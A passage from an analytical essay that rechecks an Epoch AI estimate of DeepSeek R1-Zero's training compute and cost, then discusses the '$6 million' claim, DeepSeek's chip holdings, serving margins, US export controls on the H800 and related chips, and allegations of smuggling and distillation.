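| GPU hours | 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $1 million | $202,000 |

Erdil overestimated the compute by a factor of 50 to 100 and the utilization by a factor of 10 to 20. The first error raised the cost estimate and the second lowered it, so the estimate for R1-Zero was only 5 times too high. If Erdil had used the right number of answers but still assumed 23% utilization, the estimate would have been $10,000 to $20,000, which is 10 to 20 times too low.

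### Where the batch size went wrong

The first error probably comes from a short passage in *DeepSeekMath*. It gives 64 outputs per question and adds that "the training batch size is 1024", without stating whether this counts questions or answers. Erdil took it to mean questions, which gives 65,536 answers per step.

DeepSeek's later wording suggests that the batch size in *DeepSeekMath* is a count of answers. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek describes a smaller experiment with 32 questions and 16 answers to each, "resulting in a training batch size of 512". It counts R1-Zero's batch the same way in the revised R1 paper. If it also did so in *DeepSeekMath*, each training step there had 16 questions with 64 answers to each.

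This reading accounts for a factor of 64. R1-Zero's batch was also half the size of the one in *DeepSeekMath*, and its run was somewhat longer than Erdil thought:

64 × 2 × (8,000 ÷ 10,400) ≈ 98.

Erdil correctly identified the weakest input but allowed for an error of only a factor of 2. His range should have included the other reading of the batch size, especially since the two readings differ by a factor equal to the group size.

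### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

The R1-Zero run handled about 60 to 120 tokens per second on each chip, compared with about 1,540 in V3's pretraining. This is partly because pretraining processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, while writing an answer requires a separate pass for each token, or for each pair when V3's drafting module predicts correctly. Each pass reads the model's parameters from memory again, often to do little arithmetic.

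Waiting for the longest answers probably made this worse. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, then split them into 16 batches, one for each training step. The run therefore had 650 rounds, averaging 18 minutes each, including training. At Erdil's 50 tokens per second, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22. If one answer in every round had reached the limit, writing alone would have taken 143 of the 198 hours, with many chips nearly idle towards the end of each round. DeepSeek used the drafting module partly to shorten this wait. It has not published how the time was divided.

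Erdil's time check missed this because it used the average answer length, but a round lasts until its longest answer is finished. The run took 8 days, close to Erdil's estimate of 7.4, but only by coincidence, because it had far fewer rounds than Erdil assumed and each took much longer.

The software also removes the model from the chips' memory after each phase and loads what the next phase needs, which takes time but involves no useful arithmetic.

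The check against DeepSeek's price went wrong for a related reason. DeepSeek's disclosed cost is about $5 to $10 per million tokens generated, several times the $1.10 it charged customers. Some of the difference is the cost of training on the answers. Chips could also sit idle during R1-Zero's training, which had to wait for every answer in a round, whereas a public service can start a new request whenever an answer is finished.

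### What the count leaves out

The formula counts a single forward pass for both generating an answer and training on it. But DeepSeek generated the answers with separate software, so the training software had to run each one through the model again before the backward pass. The reference model also had to process each answer. These two extra passes add about 2 FLOP per parameter each, which raises the factor from 8 to 12 and the utilization to between 2 and 3.5%. Attention could add somewhat more at an average of 8,000 tokens per answer. The questions add little computation, as those in mathematics averaged only 122 tokens.

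None of this brings utilization up to 5%, and the compute remains far below Erdil's estimate.

### How the estimate affected later work

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, *The promise of reasoning models*, by other writers at Epoch AI, used Erdil's $1 million estimate to argue that companies could quickly spend much more on reinforcement learning. The disclosed cost strengthens that argument.

The error in FLOP mattered more. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of V3's pretraining, as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1. It also inferred that reasoning training was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, partly because two models were estimated to have used more than 10²³ FLOP for it. One was R1, whose reasoning training actually took closer to 0.2 to 0.4% of V3's pretraining compute. The other was Nvidia's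 Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose figure came from 140,000 H100 hours and an assumed utilization of 30%. If Nvidia's utilization was as low as DeepSeek's, that figure is too high as well, by a factor of about ten. The essay did caution that utilization in reinforcement learning could be different.

Estimates that start from R1-Zero's disclosed hours have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilization for large training runs. At 30% of the chip's 16-bit speed, 101,000 hours comes to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 9 to 17 times too much. Epoch prefers counting operations for this reason, but that only works when the developer has disclosed how many tokens the model processed. Erdil's count was off by more than a factor of 31, the margin Epoch allows for its least certain category, "Speculative".

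Epoch AI's researchers have since assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 20% in its main text and 1 to 10% in its appendix, mostly measured against 16-bit speed. Against the same 16-bit speed, R1-Zero's utilization comes to about 2 to 3.5%, which is within the appendix's range but below the main text's. Erdil's Epoch AI essay still had its original figures in November 2025, two months after DeepSeek's disclosure.

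## What the estimate showed about the "$6 million" claim and export controls

Erdil's estimate supports DeepSeek's "$6 million" figure as the cost of chip time for the final training run, which produced the released model. Much of the dispute in early 2025 was about the cost of earlier experiments, staff, and the chips DeepSeek owned.

### What the $6 million leaves out

The disclosed training of V3 and R1 together comes to $5.87 million at $2 per GPU hour. Like DeepSeek's own figure for V3, the estimate in Erdil's Epoch AI essay excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff and administrative costs.

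The best-known objection came from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They did not dispute the GPU hours, so they and Erdil agree on that point.

Experiments are the hardest cost to estimate. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open language models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that developers usually test ideas in a thousand or more small runs so that they rarely waste a large one. He guessed that the experiments for V3's pretraining took 2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which would be $11 to $22 million at DeepSeek's rental price. That excludes side projects, such as an early version of R1 that supplied training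 data for V3.

Other companies' spending gives a rough check. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the research compute behind V3 and R1 cost $26 to $61 million, including the final runs. This cost range is imprecise because MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, and because Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's total spending relies on press reports of documents shown to investors.

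Lambert put staff costs at over $10 million a year. That is probably too low, because it comes to only about $72,000 for each of the V3 report's 139 technical authors. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

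| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs for V3 and R1 | $5.87 million | DeepSeek |
| Pretraining experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Lambert's multiple, at $2 per GPU hour |
| Staff, per year | over $10 million | Lambert |
| All of DeepSeek's operations, per year | about $500 million | Lambert |
| GPUs bought | over $500 million | Patel and colleagues |
| Servers | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

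These amounts can all be right at once, but they shouldn't be added up. A rental price already includes a share of the cost of hardware and electricity, so adding the servers to the $6 million would count the same chips twice. SemiAnalysis's own figures illustrate this. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million pays for running them all that time:

($1.6 billion + $944 million) ÷ (50,000 GPUs × 35,040 hours) = $1.45 per GPU hour.

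If the chips were in use about three-quarters of the time, each hour of use would cost $2, the price DeepSeek assumed. The $6 million pays for the equivalent of two and a half days on all 50,000 chips, out of the years of work on them that the billions pay for.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Most sources for the figure of 50,000 chips relied on SemiAnalysis. Lambert and the newsletter ChinaTalk both cited its founder, Dylan Patel. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on the firm's reporting. Amodei at first gave the figure as 50,000 H100s, and Lambert gave it as the equivalent of 50,000 A100s, an older and much slower chip. SemiAnalysis estimated only about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order, and wrote that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it.

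Denain and Wu put final training runs at 10 to 23% of computing at the other companies, which gives a reason to doubt that DeepSeek's researchers had anything like 50,000 chips to themselves. At $2 an hour, that many chips would provide $876 million of computing a year, and the final runs for V3 and R1 would make up 0.7% of it. Adding DeepSeek's other 2024 models, which were smaller, wouldn't bring the share near 10%. Chips used for trading or serving users, and H20s that hadn't been delivered, could account for much of the difference.

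SemiAnalysis and DeepSeek disagree more directly about R1. Patel and colleagues wrote that the R1 paper deliberately left out the amount of compute because it would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public story suggested. They expected the synthetic data (training examples written by a model) to have needed a lot of compute. But DeepSeek later disclosed 147,000 GPU hours for R1, of which only 5,000 went into creating the fine-tuning examples.

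The 5,000 GPU hours are plausible. The examples totaled 4.3 billion tokens. The Decoder reported DeepSeek's figure for its public service, 14,800 output tokens per second on a server with eight H800s. At that speed, 5,000 GPU hours would produce 33 billion tokens, enough to write every example almost eight times and keep the best version. The disclosure therefore counts against SemiAnalysis's explanation for the missing figure, though it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had for other work.

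A later figure is much lower than 50,000, but it comes from a leaked document, which is weak evidence for a chip count. In July 2026, what appeared to be the minutes of an investor meeting with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spread online. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That would mean DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 20,000 H100s and H800s in early 2025 unless many of those belonged to High-Flyer. The leak led DeepSeek to suspend its next funding round days later, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

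### Comparing V3 with American models

People often compare DeepSeek's $6 million, which covers only a final training run, with the billions that American companies spend in total. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei more fairly compared it with the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He accepted the $6 million figure as stated.

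On these figures, V3 cost several times less to train than Sonnet, not hundreds of times less. Compute estimates suggest a similar gap between V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 3 to 14 times as much as V3.

Amodei argued that a saving of this size was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost 3 to 4 times less by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, and equated the gap to about a factor of 2 in training cost. Multiplying the two gives a model about 8 times cheaper without any unusual breakthrough. The factor of 2 is Amodei's judgement about a competitor, and he called it generous to DeepSeek. Without it, V3 would look somewhat ahead of the trend.

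Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies is weaker, because it depends on the figure of 50,000 chips. Lambert estimated that DeepSeek spent about $500 million a year, compared with American technology companies approaching or passing $10 billion, roughly 20 times as much.

### Was R1 cheap because DeepSeek made no profit?

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Erdil thought the two models probably cost similar amounts to run and that the price gap came mainly from profit margins, which were very thin at DeepSeek and large at OpenAI. Patel and colleagues also believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share.

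There was some basis for this. In a July 2024 interview that appears in translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said DeepSeek priced its earlier model V2 slightly above cost. But a month after Erdil's essay, DeepSeek published the cost of serving V3 and R1 for one day. It had used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each:

226.75 × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072.

At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. DeepSeek described this as a profit of 545% of cost, which is 85% of revenue. Calculating from the speed of a single server gives a similar margin. Eight H800s cost $16 an hour and produce 53 million output tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $0.30, about a seventh of R1's price.

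So R1's list price was far above the cost of running it. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower than the theoretical $562,027 a day, because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and offered its app and website for free. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* later mistakenly reported the theoretical figure as what DeepSeek earned on an average day. The costs also leave out research and staff. DeepSeek may have made little money overall, as SemiAnalysis believed, but that doesn't explain the price of R1.

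Erdil could still be right about OpenAI's margin, since OpenAI has not published what o1 cost to run. He also allowed that R1 might be somewhat more efficient. R1's low cost is partly due to slow service, which lets a chip handle more users at once. DeepSeek reported an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, less than half the 50 that Erdil had assumed.

### Where the H800 fell in the export rules

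Erdil makes no claim about export controls in his essay on R1. Readers made that connection themselves, because a small, cheap training run on chips made for the Chinese market seemed to show that the controls had failed.

The United States introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. Their stated purpose was to keep China from using advanced AI for military purposes, partly by denying it the chips needed to train leading models. The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The H800's slower links kept it under the second limit, so Nvidia could legally sell it in China.

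A year later, the US government closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced on 17 October that the speed of a chip's links would no longer matter. A chip would be restricted if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance per unit of chip area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the second limit prevents companies from using larger numbers of slightly weaker chips instead.

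The performance limit is 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H800 reaches about

989 × 16 = 15,800,

more than three times the limit. Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the new density limit would catch the H800, but the old performance limit was enough to do so once the links no longer counted.

DeepSeek therefore could have bought all 2,048 of its H800s legally before the change and trained V3 on them a year after it. Amodei thought the H800s had probably shipped before the ban. The H20 was still legal when Erdil wrote. The US government later stopped its sale, then approved shipments again in July 2025, as Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes.

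### What a 2,048-chip run says about the controls

Whether V3 counts against the controls depends on what people expected them to do.

If the export controls were meant to stop any Chinese company from training a model close to the best, V3 shows that they had failed by the end of 2024. At Lambert's price of $30,000 per H100, 2,048 similar chips would cost about $61 million. An importer could hide a purchase of that size, though DeepSeek didn't need to. The chips for a much larger run would be harder to hide. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low end is 86 million GPU hours, which would take DeepSeek's 2,048 chips almost five years.

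The controls could also have made the run more expensive, but there is little sign of this in V3. The 15% of each chip that DeepSeek set aside for communication was worth at most $0.8 million of the pretraining cost. Much of the communication problem came from the slow network between servers, while the H800's reduced links are within a server. Even with the H100's full-speed links, Nvidia's speed test of V3's design took slightly more GPU hours per token than DeepSeek used.

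Export controls may have hurt DeepSeek later, when it tried to replace Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek struggled to complete a training run for its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The Ascend chips did better at running finished models.

A shortage of chips most clearly limits how many experiments a company can run and how many people it can serve, and the cost of a final training run doesn't measure either. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s to serve V3 and R1, nearly as many as it had used to train V3. At night, when fewer people were using the models, it moved some of these chips to research and training. At that average, serving would cost about $32 million a year, while OpenAI spent an estimated $1.8 billion on serving its models in 2024.

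This fits what Liang said in the July 2024 interview, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By 2026, money seems to have become a problem too. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in May, according to The Low Down. But according to the leaked minutes, Liang told investors that spending all of it on computing would not pay for a model as large as the biggest ones, which he put at about 800 billion active parameters, compared with V3's 37 billion.

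### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who can't add more chips have to use the ones they have efficiently. Once China can make its own advanced chips, the article said, it will have both good methods and plenty of computing power. The article also pointed to a black market in restricted chips and to companies remotely using chips in other countries. It made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, and Erdil's work supports those claims for the final training run.

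That doesn't show that scarcity caused the efficiency. Liang said DeepSeek studied new designs to get more out of limited resources, but he also traced multi-head latent attention to a young researcher's interest in how attention methods had developed. American companies also have strong reasons to save computing, and if Amodei's fourfold yearly trend is right, they were achieving similar savings even though they had far more chips.

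Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same run, that DeepSeek's success made the export controls more important. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more to train better models, rather than buying fewer chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too, and a company with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands, but he thought it would be very hard to hide purchases worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

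Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stricter controls before R1 came out. Still, his argument that whoever has more chips keeps an advantage when methods are shared seems stronger than the claim that a shortage of chips helps, at least while the methods are public. But his argument also depends on much larger training runs continuing to produce much better models, and a run on 2,048 chips can't test that.

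### Smuggled chips and borrowed answers

Two allegations make it harder to judge the export controls from V3's cost. One is that DeepSeek obtained smuggled chips. The United States had never allowed H100 sales to China, so Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek had 10,000 of them, as SemiAnalysis estimated, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules. According to the leaked minutes reported by ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

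None of this would change the cost of V3's final run, but it would matter for the experiments. If DeepSeek developed its methods on smuggled H100s, V3's success doesn't show what a company could achieve with legal chips alone.

The other allegation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. Lambert noted this is hard to prove because the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on training on competitors' output. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on a large scale. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that analysts said this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

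Distillation would also leave Erdil's FLOP count unchanged, because training on a token takes the same arithmetic whether a person or another model wrote it. But it would mean that an American company had paid for part of what made V3 or R1 good. The $6 million would then be the cost of following a leading company, and weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could have done alone.

### The six-month lag

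Erdil guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, six months corresponds to a factor of 2. In July 2024, Liang had put the gap between the best Chinese and international work at a factor of 4, with a factor of 2 from model design and training methods and another factor of 2 from data. That would be a year at the same rate. Amodei estimated that V3 performed like American models 7 to 10 months older, but his estimate is about capability, which also depends on how much computing each company used.

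The evidence from 2026 is also about capability, and it covers Chinese companies in general. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described the gap as closing. By late November the outlook had changed, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies.

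These figures can't confirm or refute Erdil's six-month figure. A Chinese company that nearly matches American models with far less computing might have caught up in software efficiency, or it might have trained its models on the American models' answers. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much computing the company used and where its training data came from.
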